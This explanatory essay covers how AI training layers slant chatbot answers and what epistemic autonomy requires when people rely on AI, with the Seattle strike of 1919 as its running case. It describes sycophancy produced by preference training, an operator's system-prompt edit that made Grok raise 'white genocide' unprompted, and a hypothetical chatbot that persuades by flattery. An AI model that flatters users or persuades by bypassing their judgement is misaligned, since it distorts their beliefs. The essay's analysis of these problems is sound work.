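# Epistemic autonomy and human oversight when AI systems shape what people believe

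## How training shapes what an AI system says

Epistemic autonomy means governing one's own beliefs, which includes relying on other people and sources for reasons one can assess and revise. Human oversight of AI is the ability of people to understand, check, correct and override an AI system. Chatbots bear on both. They run on large language models, which are programs that generate text after training on a very large collection of writing. Many people now ask chatbots questions they would once have taken to a newspaper or reference book, and they get answers without seeing how they were produced. If an answer is slanted, it can slant what people believe, including what they believe about AI. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports that 1.2 billion people use the company's products, chiefly ChatGPT, each week. That is the company's own count, and it covers every kind of use, from history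 homework to spreadsheet formulas.

The question of whether the Seattle general strike of 1919 was justified can show how a slant gets into an AI system's answer. The strike, the first general strike in the United States, began on 6 February, and 65,000 workers stopped work until 11 February. *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) used it as one of two cases in an experiment on AI-written history. The main facts are on record, but whether the strike was justified depends on what one thinks of strikes. An AI system's answer draws on the text from which the model first learned, later training with ratings and rules, instructions that the user does not see, and often documents that the system looks up on the spot. Different people make the choices at each of these layers, and hardly any of them have the Seattle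 strike in mind.

### The text a model learns from

Pre-training is the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text from a very large collection. Zuckerman (2025), in *Gramsci's Nightmare*, a talk on AI and culture, gives the example of "the car drove down the", which is more likely to be followed by "road" than by "sofa". The model learns that cars drive on roads from the statistics of words, without anyone programming it in, and it learns attitudes the same way. In Zuckerman's example, a model writing a sentence about a working woman is three to six times as likely to make her a nurse or a teacher as to give her a job stereotypically associated with men. Similarly, a model's account of Seattle will depend on whether the writing it learned from mostly mentioned general strikes alongside low wages or alongside public disorder.

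Everyone who ever put text online helped choose what an AI system learns from, as did the developers who decide which text to collect and which to filter out. Zuckerman looked himself up in C4, a widely used collection of web pages. Wikipedia ranks second among its sources and the *New York Times* fourth. His blog ranks 42,458th, with 400,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), which is higher than he is comfortable with. Writers from rich Western countries supply far more than their share of the text.

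Governments also influence what models say. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, compared models' answers across languages and found them more favourable to governments in the languages of countries with less media freedom. Because this comparison is correlational, they also used other evidence, including a search for state-coordinated media in open training collections and experiments in which they varied the pre-training text. They ran their audits in 2023 and 2024, and the models have changed since. Messing, a co-author, later gave newer models the first half of phrases from state media, and they completed the phrases substantially more often than the older models did. This shows that the newer models have memorised more of the text, but not that their answers express its political views.

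In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled documents from the published training data of three models, OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, and used other language models to classify them as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. In the pre-training collections, only about 5.4% of documents on average were political, and left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by between 1.66 and 2.55 to one.

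Ceron and colleagues then asked whether the models' stances follow the data. For each of eight policy issues, they scored a collection as (S − O)/(S + O), where S and O are the numbers of documents supporting and opposing a position, so 60 documents in favour and 40 against give 0.2. They scored the models on the same issues using 239 statements from European voting-advice websites. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.88, where 1 would be a perfect linear fit.

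That association is strong, but it comes from only eight issues and three fairly small models, and it does not by itself establish cause. The classifier also makes mistakes. In a test on news articles, it caught 75% of the right-leaning pieces but only 59% of the left-leaning ones, which would make the left's surplus look smaller than it is. But more than 90% of the documents in these collections are neutral, so misclassifying even a small share of them could shift the ratio in either direction. The right to strike is not among the eight issues, but the best guess from these figures is that a model with no further instructions would lean towards the strikers in Seattle.

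### Ratings and written rules

After pre-training, a model can continue text but does not reliably answer questions. In the later stages, called post-training, developers shape its behaviour with ratings, examples and written rules. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) outlines the usual procedure. People judge the model's answers, and developers use those judgements to train a second model, the preference model, to predict which of several answers a person would like best. They then adjust the language model so that its answers earn high scores from the preference model. Many developers now add training text that they generate from a written statement of principles, called a specification or a constitution. Training still relies on many people. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) mentions tens of thousands who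 rate outputs for a living.

At this layer, a company writes the rules and a workforce applies them, along with its own tastes. This mostly affects how the system answers. If the rules call for balance on contested political questions, the reply about Seattle will set out the workers' case and the city's case without giving a verdict. A balanced layout can still favor one side, because one case has to come first and one will get more space.

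It is less clear how far post-training moves a model's politics. Ceron and colleagues could examine this stage for only one of the three models, OLMo 3. Political documents made up about 2.5% of its post-training data, a smaller share than in its pre-training data, but the balance was more lopsided. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by 6.28 to one in the worked examples and by 4.46 to one in the preference data. Yet in most of the models, the match between data and stance existed before any post-training, and it persisted afterwards. Post-training therefore seems to have preserved an existing lean. Developers who set out to change a model's politics might well get a different result.

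Ratings can also produce sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user rather than answer accurately. This side effect has little to do with political leaning, and it can arise even though no developer wants it. Suppose that a rater who sympathises with unions asks about the Seattle strike in words that reveal her sympathy. Given two equally accurate answers, she prefers the one that calls the strike justified. A rater who dislikes unions prefers the other. Over many such choices, the verdicts on the strike cancel out, but both raters have rewarded agreement with the person asking, so the preference model learns to score agreement highly. Further training then pushes the language model towards answers that score well. The finished model tends to side with the view that the user's wording reveals, even when that view is wrong.

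Timing makes this worse, because raters and users approve of an answer moments after reading it, while the harm from a pleasant mistake appears later, if at all, when no feedback is collected. Sharma and colleagues note that most preference data capture short-term preferences. They offer some evidence from user feedback on Claude, made by Anthropic, where Sharma and McCain worked at the time. They flagged conversations with "disempowerment potential", meaning a risk of leaving users with distorted beliefs, or with judgements and actions that do not fit their own values. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up at a higher rate than the baseline. In a separate test on artificial prompts, a preference model trained to reward helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes scored the more disempowering reply higher.

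This supports the first link in the chain, that people approve of answers that may not serve them. It does not show that training on those clicks made any model more sycophantic. People who press feedback buttons are not a random sample of users, and Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that some people may simply have a lasting preference for deferring.

### The system prompt and retrieved documents

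After training, two more layers shape the model's answer when a user asks a question. One is the system prompt, a set of instructions from the developer or operator (a business that builds its own product on a developer's model). The model reads it before the user's message, and the user usually can't see it. Zuckerman notes that a model asked for a red velvet cake recipe may also receive hundreds of other instructions about personality, style of reasoning and things to avoid. If a publisher of school software told the model to act as a patient history teacher and take no sides, and a trade union wrote a warmer prompt for the chatbot on its website, the same model would give two different accounts of 1919.

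A company can rewrite a system prompt without retraining the model, and the change reaches all users of the product at once. This happened in May 2025, when xAI's chatbot Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in reply to unrelated questions. Zuckerman takes such edits as a sign that pre-training firmly fixes a model's outlook, since an owner who could retrain the model as they liked would not need crude instructions. His reasoning is plausible, but he is guessing at what xAI's engineers had already tried.

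Many systems also search the web or a store of documents and give the model the results along with the question. OpenAI says that the use of search in ChatGPT has nearly tripled in a year. What the model sees depends on whoever runs the search index and ranks its results, and on publishers, who can let the system's crawlers in or keep them out. Retrieval is the most visible layer because answers often include links. A reader who sees that the search turned up a labour-history site can allow for any bias in that source. But the links show only what the system fetched, not why the answer stressed one passage and dropped another, which still depends partly on the model's earlier training.

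### Latent and prompted bias

Latent bias is a slant that comes from training and appears without anyone asking for it in the conversation. Prompted bias is a slant that someone requested in an instruction. Shu and colleagues call the second kind "prompting bias" and mainly have users in mind, such as someone who asks for a conservative account of the strike. An operator's slanted system prompt also produces prompted bias, although a reader who neither requested the slant nor saw the prompt can't distinguish it from latent bias. Developers can also train latent bias into a model on purpose.

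To compare the two, Shu and colleagues had 1,912 people in the United States read summaries of the Seattle strike and of the 1968 student protests that led to Ethnic Studies departments. Each participant was randomly assigned Wikipedia's version, a default version from OpenAI's model GPT-4o, or a GPT-4o version with a liberal or a conservative framing. All the versions were factually accurate but differed in emphasis. Participants then gave their opinions on related matters, such as whether strikes are appropriate, on a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

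Readers of Wikipedia averaged 3.47, compared with 3.57 for readers of the default AI version, 3.67 for the liberal version and 3.36 for the conservative version. All three differences from Wikipedia were statistically significant. The default version, which nobody had asked to slant, moved opinion about half as far as the deliberately liberal one. GPT-4o's liberal framing persisted when the researchers removed the default prompt's instruction to write as a "historian and teacher", which suggests that the framing came from training rather than from that instruction.

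The finding has several limitations. When Shu and colleagues analysed liberals, moderates and conservatives separately, the default version had no detectable effect in any group, and a further analysis gave moderate evidence that it had none. The liberal version had an effect in all three. Wikipedia also has leanings, so the experiment compares two sources without measuring how far either is from neutral. It also covers only two events and one model, which newer models have since surpassed. In *AI's hidden bias*, an AlphaGalileo press release on the study, Karell, the senior author, calls the effects modest and adds that they could compound in people who often use chatbots for facts. This is possible, but the experiment involved only a single sitting and could not test it.

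### An AI answer beside a newspaper and an encyclopedia

Slanted sources existed long before AI, and a reader in 1919 could buy a newspaper on either side of the strike. But the amount a reader can learn about the source from the page itself has changed.

| | Newspaper article | Wikipedia entry | AI answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named author | Usually a byline, with an editor and a publisher behind it | Many volunteers, often under pseudonyms | None, only the company's brand |
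| Visible sources | People and documents named in the text, some of them anonymous | Footnotes | Links if the system searched, otherwise often none |
| Edit history | Correction notices | A public log of every change | No public log |
| Stability over time | Fixed in print, editable online | Changes, but old versions stay available | Can change with each asking, and with each new model or system prompt |
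| Variation between readers | Same text for everyone who buys the edition | Same text for everyone who reads that language version | Varies with wording, language and chance, and in some products with stored details about the user |

Farrell and colleagues would group all three columns together. They argue that large models are best understood as a cultural technology that, like print, library catalogues and Wikipedia, gives people access to what others have written. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is dealing with thousands of earlier applicants, and someone who asks about Seattle is dealing with a crowd of historians, journalists and bloggers. Unlike a catalogue, which points to their books, a model recombines their words into a new text that none of them wrote, so there is no single document behind the answer for a reader to check.

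Farrell and colleagues also observe that the checks on print developed slowly. Editors, peer review and libel law exist because people worked to establish them, with varied success and constant revision. So the gaps in the right-hand column may exist partly because the technology is new. The columns for older media also have gaps. Newspapers print unsigned editorials, and few readers open Wikipedia's log.

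Variation in what readers see is harder to attribute to the technology being new. Neighbours who take the same newspaper can argue about its politics because they have read the same words, and over the years the paper gets a reputation. If they ask a chatbot about Seattle, they may get different answers, and neither can tell whether an odd phrase reflects a consistent leaning or chance. Ceron and colleagues faced the same problem when they measured the stances of their models. They put each statement in six wordings, combined each wording with twelve different instructions and sampled every combination thirty times, which produced 2,160 answers per statement, whereas a person who asks once sees only one.

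## What epistemic autonomy is, and when relying on a source is compatible with it

When a person asks a chatbot about the Seattle strike and believes the reply, she accepts something she did not find out herself. People have long done the same with newspapers, teachers and doctors. Philosophers disagree about how much a person can rely on such sources and still govern her own beliefs. Hardly any of them rule it out entirely, so the harder question is what must be true of her, or of the source, for the reliance to be compatible with autonomy.

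### Thinking for oneself and its limits

Kant gave the ideal of thinking for oneself its most famous form when he told his readers to have the courage to use their own understanding. He described intellectual immaturity as the inability to use it without another person's help. In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a collection on epistemic autonomy, Matheson and Lougheed see his motto echoed in an open letter from nearly 30 scholars at Princeton, Harvard and Yale, who urged new students to think for themselves.

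Taken literally, the advice leads to strong epistemic egoism, the view that people should believe only what they have established with their own faculties. Matheson and Lougheed quote the philosopher Elizabeth Fricker, who described the egoist as someone who "takes no one else's word for anything". Fricker thought a human being who tried to live this way would be paranoid, cognitively lacking or deeply incoherent.

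Linda Zagzebski also argues that egoism is incoherent. *Ethical and epistemic egoism and the ideal of autonomy* (2007) distinguishes three degrees of egoism and argues that none of them is coherent. *Self-trust and the natural desire for truth* (2013) gives part of the reason, which is that a person has to trust her own faculties before she can use them to check anything, just as she can't test her eyesight without looking. Consistency then requires the same basic trust in other people, presumably because their faculties are much like hers. This is a good argument against refusing all testimony, but it doesn't establish which sources to trust, and it isn't obvious that a language model's faculties are similar enough to a person's for the argument to apply.

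A more practical objection is that egoists would know very little. Hardwig's *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) begins with a list of things he believed without having the evidence, including that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car kept stalling because of its carburettor. He could imagine collecting the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them. If he insisted on collecting all the evidence himself, he wrote, his beliefs would be cruder and less reliable, which would make him less rational.

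Hardwig proposed instead that B can rationally believe p if B has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe p. Suppose that p is the diagnosis of Hardwig's own irregular heartbeat, A is his doctor, and B is Hardwig. Only the doctor has the evidence, but Hardwig has good reasons to think that the doctor has made the necessary inquiry. These reasons make his belief rational even if he could not follow the doctor's reasoning. Because they concern the doctor rather than his heart, they add nothing to the case for the diagnosis. If B trusts C, who trusts A, somebody at the end of the chain must still have the evidence.

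Epistemic dependence means holding a belief because a source says so, without having the source's evidence. Hardwig thought it was often obligatory. In his view, a layman can't rationally refuse to defer to people he acknowledges as experts, and he should not read up on his symptoms and then diagnose himself. Hardwig admitted that such dependence undermines intellectual autonomy, and he called Kant's "think for oneself" a romantic ideal.

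Hardwig and the egoist therefore both define autonomy as independence from other people, but Hardwig thinks a rational person will often give it up. Many later writers have kept autonomy as an ideal but changed the definition. *Socializing Intellectual Autonomy* (2020), a Cardiff University blog post, distinguishes self-governance (regulating one's own thinking) from self-reliance (doing without other people's efforts). For example, someone who carefully chooses her doctor governs herself without being self-reliant.

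Zagzebski (2014), in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, argues that believing on authority can be justified even for someone who accepts the modern value of autonomy. A self-directing person can conclude that somebody else is better placed to find the truth. Zagzebski thinks the authority's judgement should then replace the person's own reasons on the matter, not be weighed alongside them. Philosophers call this view preemptionism.

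In *Against Intellectual Autonomy*, Neil Levy (2023) argues for dropping the word "autonomy", which he calls a misleading label for a virtue that consists in thinking with others and responding intelligently to what they say. He has since used the term himself. In *How We Govern Our Minds Through Others* (October 2026), Carter and Levy argue that any epistemic autonomy worth valuing requires dependence on other people, and on tools and technology too. If they are right, using a chatbot no more surrenders autonomy than using a library does. But it still matters how a person depends on a source. According to T. M. Scanlon (1972), as quoted by Matheson and Lougheed, an autonomous person may rely on another's judgement, but must be ready to give independent reasons for thinking it likely to be correct, and to weigh it against contrary evidence.

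### Autonomy by degrees and by domain

Reliance on AI usually leaves people with partial autonomy. Bracker and van Woudenberg's *Infringements of AI on Epistemic Autonomy* (2026) treats autonomy as a set of features that each come in degrees. An autonomous person figures things out herself, trusts others with good reason, forms beliefs without bypassing her own cognitive competences, and believes conscientiously.

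Bracker and van Woudenberg illustrate this with two users of Grammarly, a program that corrects writing, both named Agnes. One is a nine-year-old whose autonomy in using it is minimal, because she lacks the competence to judge what it proposes. The other is a professional editor who has that competence, so her autonomy remains high. They also describe "autonomy self-deception", in which a person keeps up an illusion of competence while becoming dependent. An example would be an editor who stopped reading the corrections but still believed she was checking them.

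Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025), in *Autonomy by Design*, divide autonomy by field of skill. A doctor may lose the ability to judge scans without software but keep her command of her finances and politics. Within each field, they look at competence, the ability to make informed judgements, and authenticity, which requires that the values behind a decision are the person's own. They think some losses are acceptable. A programmer who gives up some of her ability to write code may be better off if she writes better programs with an AI assistant. They consider losing control over one's decisions or values much worse.

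Their paper is mostly about professionals who use AI to support decisions, so applying it to someone who asks about 1919 extends its argument. She has no professional skill to lose, but she does have values, and whether a strike was justified depends on them. The University of Oxford's *Epistemic Autonomy*, the website of a research project that Levy leads, makes the same distinction: deferring to an expert about whether a vaccine is safe seems much less troubling than deferring about whether the community should come before the individual. The Seattle question involves both facts and values, and a chatbot can address both in one paragraph.

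### Accuracy, independence and agency

Autonomy is different from accuracy. Someone who believes a rumour about Seattle that happens to be true has an accurate belief but has done nothing to govern it. A careful reader who compares three histories can still be wrong if all three repeat the same mistake. Autonomy is also different from independence, for the reasons Hardwig's critics give. Even a historian who works only from the police reports of 1919 depends on the police who wrote them.

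Epistemic agency is closer to autonomy, and writers often use the terms interchangeably. Coeckelbergh (2025), in *AI and Epistemic Agency*, uses "epistemic agency" to mean people's control over forming and revising their beliefs. In an example he takes from another philosopher, Claire grew up among racists and believes that white people like her are superior. She later learns that no scientific evidence supports this. She remains free to change her mind, but propaganda aimed at her, a circle of like-minded contacts online or a steady supply of misleading statistics can make that harder and so reduce her agency.

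A person can have this control and use it badly. Someone might pick a guru at random and never ask whether he is right, though she could leave at any time. She has plenty of agency but little autonomy, because she couldn't give or revise any reason for relying on him. The line between agency and autonomy is partly stipulated, and some philosophers regard autonomy as central to agency. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) also applies the term "epistemic agents" to AI systems, whereas Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, deny that language models are epistemic agents. Users' autonomy doesn't depend on which view is right.

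### The argument from hidden training

If autonomy allows dependence but sets terms for it, one can doubt that AI meets the terms without believing that everybody should think alone. The doubt can be put as an argument in four steps:

1. Reliance on a source preserves autonomy only if one could notice reasons to distrust it and respond to them.
2. For an AI source, many such reasons lie in its training.
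3. Ordinary users can neither see that training nor correct for it.
4. So ordinary reliance on AI weakens autonomy.

The word "could" in premise 1 means that if the source became unreliable, signs of this would reach the person relying on it and change what she believes. She doesn't have to check every answer. A patient who would leave her surgeon on hearing of three botched operations meets this condition even if there have been none. The condition is weaker than Scanlon's requirement because she doesn't need to have a case for the surgeon ready.

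The conclusion is also a matter of degree, because premise 2 covers many reasons for distrust but not all of them. A user who knows nothing about training can still catch a wrong date or a broken link. So the argument can show at most that reliance weakens autonomy, and that it does so more for some people and questions than for others, as Bracker and van Woudenberg would expect.

### Whether a good track record is enough

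A reliabilist would reject premise 1. Reliabilism, which Alvin Goldman developed, is the theory that a belief is justified if the process that caused it tends to produce true beliefs, even if the believer doesn't know that it does. A child who sees a dog has a justified belief that there is a dog, although she knows nothing about optics. If a chatbot's answers are mostly true, people who believe them are in the child's position, and it is hard to see what being able to notice reasons for distrust would add to their justification.

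Another argument is that if a source reliably outperforms you, mixing your own judgement into its answers will tend to lower your accuracy. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) sets out this argument for AI systems but goes on to reject the preemptionism it supports. Suppose a system answers 95 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. A user who overrules 20 of its answers at random will, on average, spoil 19 correct answers and fix one mistake, leaving her with 77 correct answers instead of 95.

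But suppose she can sometimes tell when the system is wrong. She overrules only four answers, three of which were mistakes, and now has 97 correct answers. For yes-or-no questions, overruling improves her score whenever more than half of the answers she overrules are wrong. So the track-record argument is strongest for a user who cannot tell good answers from bad, and by premise 1 such a user is already badly placed. Deferring on every answer may well be her best policy. It can also be compatible with premise 1, as long as she monitors the system's record and would stop deferring if it got worse.

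Hila (2025), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, accepts that language models can reliably pass on information whose basis people have already established. He denies that this gives users "reflective knowledge", which requires a person to understand why a claim is true or, failing that, to evaluate the reliability of its source. An engineer can apply Pythagoras' theorem without knowing a proof, but only because other people have understood one. Hila worries that reliable AI answers will remove the incentive to gain that kind of understanding. A committed reliabilist won't be persuaded by his definition, since Goldman argued that justification doesn't need reflection, but might still share his worry, because a reliable supply of information depends on people establishing its basis.

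One can accept Goldman's theory and still keep premise 1, because the theory is about when a belief is justified and the premise is about when a person governs her beliefs. The child who sees the dog has a justified belief, but nobody would call her a model of intellectual self-government. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) makes a related distinction by treating accuracy as necessary but not sufficient for warranted reliance, because users also need grounds to inspect an answer, contest it or withhold their trust.

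Even by the reliabilist's own standard, it is unclear which tasks a chatbot performs reliably. The process that produced a belief might be described as "asking a chatbot", "asking a chatbot for a date" or "asking a chatbot whether a strike was justified", and these could have very different success rates. Philosophers call this the generality problem. A user who has found a chatbot's dates correct for months learns little about how reliably it judges whether a strike was justified. For some questions, no ground truth is available to check the answers against. *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (2026) discusses recommendations of this kind and cites evidence that seemingly irrelevant features of the context can sway a model's judgement.

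Personal experience with a system is a poor substitute for a record of its performance. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "calibration debt" for a growing gap between how much people rely on a system and how much reliance the evidence warrants. Each satisfactory answer raises reliance a little, while severe failures may be too rare to lower it again. The paper is a perspective article and doesn't measure the gap, but the mechanism it describes is plausible, since most people who are pleased with an answer about Seattle never find out whether it was a good one.

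A track record also applies only to the system that produced it. After a change like the one to Grok's instructions, the name and interface stay the same, but the months of good answers came from a configuration that no longer exists. Companies do announce major new models, so some changes are public. But a reliabilist can say that a belief came from a reliable process only if the process has stayed the same long enough to have a success rate, and an outsider often can't tell whether it has.

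A modest form of Premise 1 survives these objections. A source's good record can justify deferring to it, even wholesale, on the kinds of questions the record covers. But this deference preserves the user's autonomy only while she, or somebody she would hear from, could find out that the record no longer holds.

### Nobody inspects a doctor's training

Hardwig's patient knows almost nothing about how his doctor learned medicine. Hardwig thought the patient could spot an obvious quack by asking the right questions, but would generally need to know what doctors know to confirm a suspicion about a plausible doctor. Many of the reasons to distrust a doctor come from her training too, such as a bad medical school or a professor with a pet theory. If patients can still rely on doctors autonomously, it is not obvious why hidden training should matter with AI.

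The objection is right that nobody needs to inspect a source's training if something else can justify relying on it. For doctors, accountability is one of several such justifications. A doctor who tells a patient that his heartbeat is harmless takes responsibility for that claim. He can ask her why she thinks so, and a licensing board or a court can ask her later. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) argues that a language model can't vouch for a claim in this way, because although it carries traces of the countless human assertions in its training text, no speaker in the exchange takes responsibility for what it says.

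A developer could reply that it stands behind its product, as a car maker does. That is partly true, and the law could require more of it. But the company vouches for the product in general, and nobody there decided to assert that the Seattle strikers had a fair case. Accountability is also only indirectly connected with autonomy. It gives a doctor a motive to be careful, so her patient has a reason to trust her even without seeing her training. A developer that was equally accountable would give its users the same reason for trust.

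Patients can also get second opinions. Hardwig pointed out that asking other physicians about a cardiologist doesn't restore a patient's independence, because it only extends and refines their reliance on experts. But it can reveal reasons for distrust, which is all premise 1 requires. Quattrociocchi and colleagues argue that generative AI makes such comparison less likely. A search engine offers a range of documents for the user to judge, whereas a chatbot turns them into a single fluent answer, so evaluation becomes optional.

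People can still check a chatbot's answer, even though doing so is optional. Anyone can open Wikipedia in another tab, and some chatbots provide links. A second chatbot is a weaker check because it may have learned from much the same text, but human experts can also share sources, as when two cardiologists went to the same medical school. The difference lies in people's habits and in how independent the sources are, and either could change.

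Doctors and older machines also give signs when something is going wrong. In an example from Buijsman and colleagues, a radiologist who sees that a patient in an MRI scanner isn't holding his breath knows that the image will be inaccurate and pauses the scan. AI systems usually lack such signals. Chatbots do often tell users that they are unsure, so Lange's claim that AI systems don't exhibit hesitation or self-doubt is too strong for them. But these expressions of doubt are useful only if they appear more often when the answer is wrong, and Buijsman and colleagues note that measuring an AI system's uncertainty remains a serious challenge.

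Many of the reasons for distrust do lie in training, as Premise 2 says, but this alone doesn't put them out of a user's reach. A slant caused by training may still show in the answers, where a comparison can reveal it. Shu and colleagues found the liberal framing in GPT-4o's default history without access to its training data, though they needed a comparison text and a large experiment, whereas an individual reader has one answer and perhaps ten minutes. The premise also omits the system prompt and the retrieved documents, which can supply reasons for distrust too.

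That leaves a heavy load for premise 3. Lange's own proposal shows how heavy. He would have people treat the output of a proven AI system as a strong reason to weigh with their other reasons, and withhold or revisit deference in four situations:

- The question lies outside the field in which the system has proved itself.
- There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable person or system disagrees.
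- The user has reasons of her own that the system plausibly did not consider.

This advice is sensible and would preserve autonomy on almost any of the accounts above. But it works only for people who can tell when they are in one of these situations. A woman who has her great-grandfather's letters from the strike knows that she has evidence the chatbot lacks. We need experiments, rather than philosophy, to find out whether she could also tell that the chatbot's account is slanted, or allow for the slant if somebody told her about it.

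### Three hard cases

If people believed everything they were told by an oracle that is always right, the resulting beliefs would be perfect by the reliabilist's standard. J. Adam Carter, who co-wrote the book with Levy, would still find something missing. Tweedt explains in *Autonomous knowledge*, a review of Carter's earlier book of that title, that Carter thinks knowledge requires autonomy as well as justified true belief. The knowledge must come about through the person, and an external device must not compel it.

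But an oracle doesn't have to compel anyone. Suppose one user has tested it against things she could check, and would stop believing it if it began to fail. Another believes it because he likes its voice, and would go on believing it whatever it told him. All their beliefs are true, and may be the same, but only the first user governs hers. Premise 1 distinguishes the two users correctly because it concerns what they would do if there were reasons to distrust the oracle, even though there never are any.

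It is harder to explain why the second user should care, because he will never be wrong. Matheson and Lougheed observe that someone who simply believes what a reliable person tells him may lack understanding, which partly involves seeing how things fit together. This may be true of the second user, but it may also be true of the first. The first user is protected if her source fails, but the oracle by stipulation never fails, so her protection is worth very little here, as a reliabilist can fairly say. It is worth more when the source is more likely to fail, and we can't assume that a real system never will.

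A summary of the Seattle strike can be accurate in every sentence and still dwell on low wages while passing quickly over the disruption to the city. Fact-checking won't reveal this slant, and a reader who relies on the summary forms her view on evidence that something else selected for her. Matheson and Lougheed discuss a juror, Sally, in a similar position. The judge has excluded some evidence as likely to mislead the jury, so Sally can't assess all of it for herself, and to that extent she lacks epistemic autonomy. Defenders of excluding such evidence reply that it helps juries reach true verdicts.

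Sally is better placed than the reader of the summary. She can know that a judge has excluded evidence and roughly why, and she has heard lawyers for both sides argue. The reader may not suspect any selection, and if it comes from a latent bias, nobody chose it to help her find the truth. The summary fits the argument better than the oracle does, because the source is still accurate, a flawless record on facts would not reveal the problem, and the reasons for distrust come from the source's training. The problem is also easy to remedy in principle, since a second account with a different emphasis would show the reader what the first one played down.

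Finally, suppose that Claire discusses her belief in white superiority with a chatbot, which persuades her to give it up. Her view of the world is now truer, but whether she has also gained autonomy depends on how the chatbot persuaded her. If it gave her evidence that she could follow and check, and answered her objections until she had none left, then she changed her mind through her own competences, as she might have with a patient friend. If it flattered her, or made claims faster than she could assess them, it bypassed those competences, and she was lucky that it pushed her toward the truth.

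When a conversation persuades someone of something true, a useful check is whether the same techniques could as easily have persuaded her of something false. If so, the outcome is good but she did not control it. The check is not decisive, because even good arguments can mislead someone who lacks the background to see what they leave out. A student doesn't lose her autonomy whenever a teacher persuades her of something she can't fully verify.

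Claire's autonomy also depends on what happens afterwards. She may now read things she used to dismiss, and so become better at noticing when she is wrong. Matheson and Lougheed describe Robin McKenna's argument that methods closer to marketing than to evidence may sometimes promote intellectual autonomy, by getting people to reason critically about a subject they had refused to consider. A push that bypassed Claire's judgement that evening could therefore leave her with more autonomy a year later. It could also leave her with a habit of taking her disagreements to the chatbot and keeping whatever conclusion it reaches. That would be belief offloading, and she would have replaced one unexamined authority with another that happened to be right about race.

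## What people can find out about how a model was trained

According to premise 3 of the argument from hidden training, ordinary users can't see an AI system's training and can't correct for it. Whether they can see it depends on what "see" means. A woman who reads a chatbot's account of the Seattle strike may know that the system was trained. She may also know what in the training shaped the answer, such as a surplus of left-leaning documents or an instruction to take no sides. Or she may notice that her opinion of strikes has changed since she read it. She can't learn of that change from a document about the model, because it is a fact about her, and finding out how often people notice such changes takes experiments on readers. Surveys show how many people know that training happened, and a growing number of published documents offer some information about what it contained.

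### What the public thinks a chatbot does

*Americans and AI 2026* (2026), Pew Research Center's February survey of 5,119 adults, found that chatbots are the first thing that comes to mind for 29% of US adults when they think of AI. About four in ten adults use chatbots to search for information, and 13% use them to get news. In April, YouGov found that only 34% of Americans could say what "LLM" stands for, and 48% were not sure. But that question tested vocabulary, and someone can understand a technology without knowing its abbreviation.

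In August 2025, the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research surveyed 2,301 American adults about AI technology itself, with responses weighted to be nationally representative. In *How do people think AI works?*, Mishra (2026) reanalysed the public data and reported the answers to two multiple-choice questions.

| Question | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| How AI systems learn to write | They read huge amounts of text | 39% |
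| | Programmers wrote down rules for how to write | 33% |
| | People typed in answers to millions of questions | 23% |
| What AI does when it responds | It looks up the exact answer in a database | 45% |
| | It guesses the next words from patterns it learned | 28% |
| | It follows a script of prewritten responses | 21% |
| | A human in the background writes the answer | 6% |

Mishra counts 39% as right on the question about learning and 28% on the question about responding. With four options, blind guessing would produce 25% right answers, so the 28% is within the survey's margin of error of 3.2 percentage points. But people weren't simply guessing, since nearly half of them chose the database. Regular users did no better than everyone else, with 27% choosing the right answer and 44% the database, so using a chatbot doesn't seem to teach people much about how it works.

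The scoring is a little harsh. Large amounts of text are the right answer for pre-training, but in post-training, developers write rules and workers write sample answers. Someone who chose either of these "wrong" options may have had part of the truth in mind. A chatbot that searches the web also looks things up, although it doesn't fetch a finished answer. The results Mishra reports include no question about ratings, which don't obviously fit any of the popular pictures.

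Mishra suspects that picturing a chatbot as a database leads people to trust it too much. The survey can't confirm this, but the picture would at least make people suspicious of the wrong things. Someone who imagines a database will worry that an entry is wrong or out of date, but has less reason to wonder why an answer about Seattle focuses on wages.

People are much more aware that chatbots make mistakes. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025, and 70% said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. Of those who answered a question about checking its output, about three-quarters said they checked it at least some of the time. The survey doesn't show how many people know about training, because it opened with a definition saying that generative AI works from patterns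 learned from huge amounts of data. In Britain, a 2025/26 survey by the government's science and technology department, DSIT, found that 74% were concerned that information from AI might be inaccurate.

Expecting AI tools to make errors is different from expecting them to be slanted. The closest evidence on slant is from Which?'s *Consumer use and attitudes towards AI search tools*, a survey of 4,189 British adults in September 2025. Among the 2,092 who used AI to search, 30% thought the tools were independent or unbiased to a reasonable or great extent, 55% thought they were only to some extent or not at all, and 14% did not know. But "independent or unbiased" covers commercial influence as well as politics, so a sceptical answer could come from someone who expects the chatbot to recommend an advertiser's product.

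Most people know that a chatbot can be wrong, and many suspect that it is biased, but only a minority can say even roughly where a bias would come from. To find out what shaped a particular system, they would need information from the company that built it or from someone who has tested it.

### Training data in law and in practice

Since August 2025, Article 53 of the European Union's AI Act has required companies that bring new general-purpose models to the European market to publish a summary of the content they used for training. Under the European Commission's template, they name the large public datasets they used and say whether they licensed data or used their customers' conversations. They also list the main websites they copied, which for large companies are the top 10% of domains by amount of content. The Commission has been able to fine companies that break these rules since August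 2026. Companies have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models that were on the market before August 2025.

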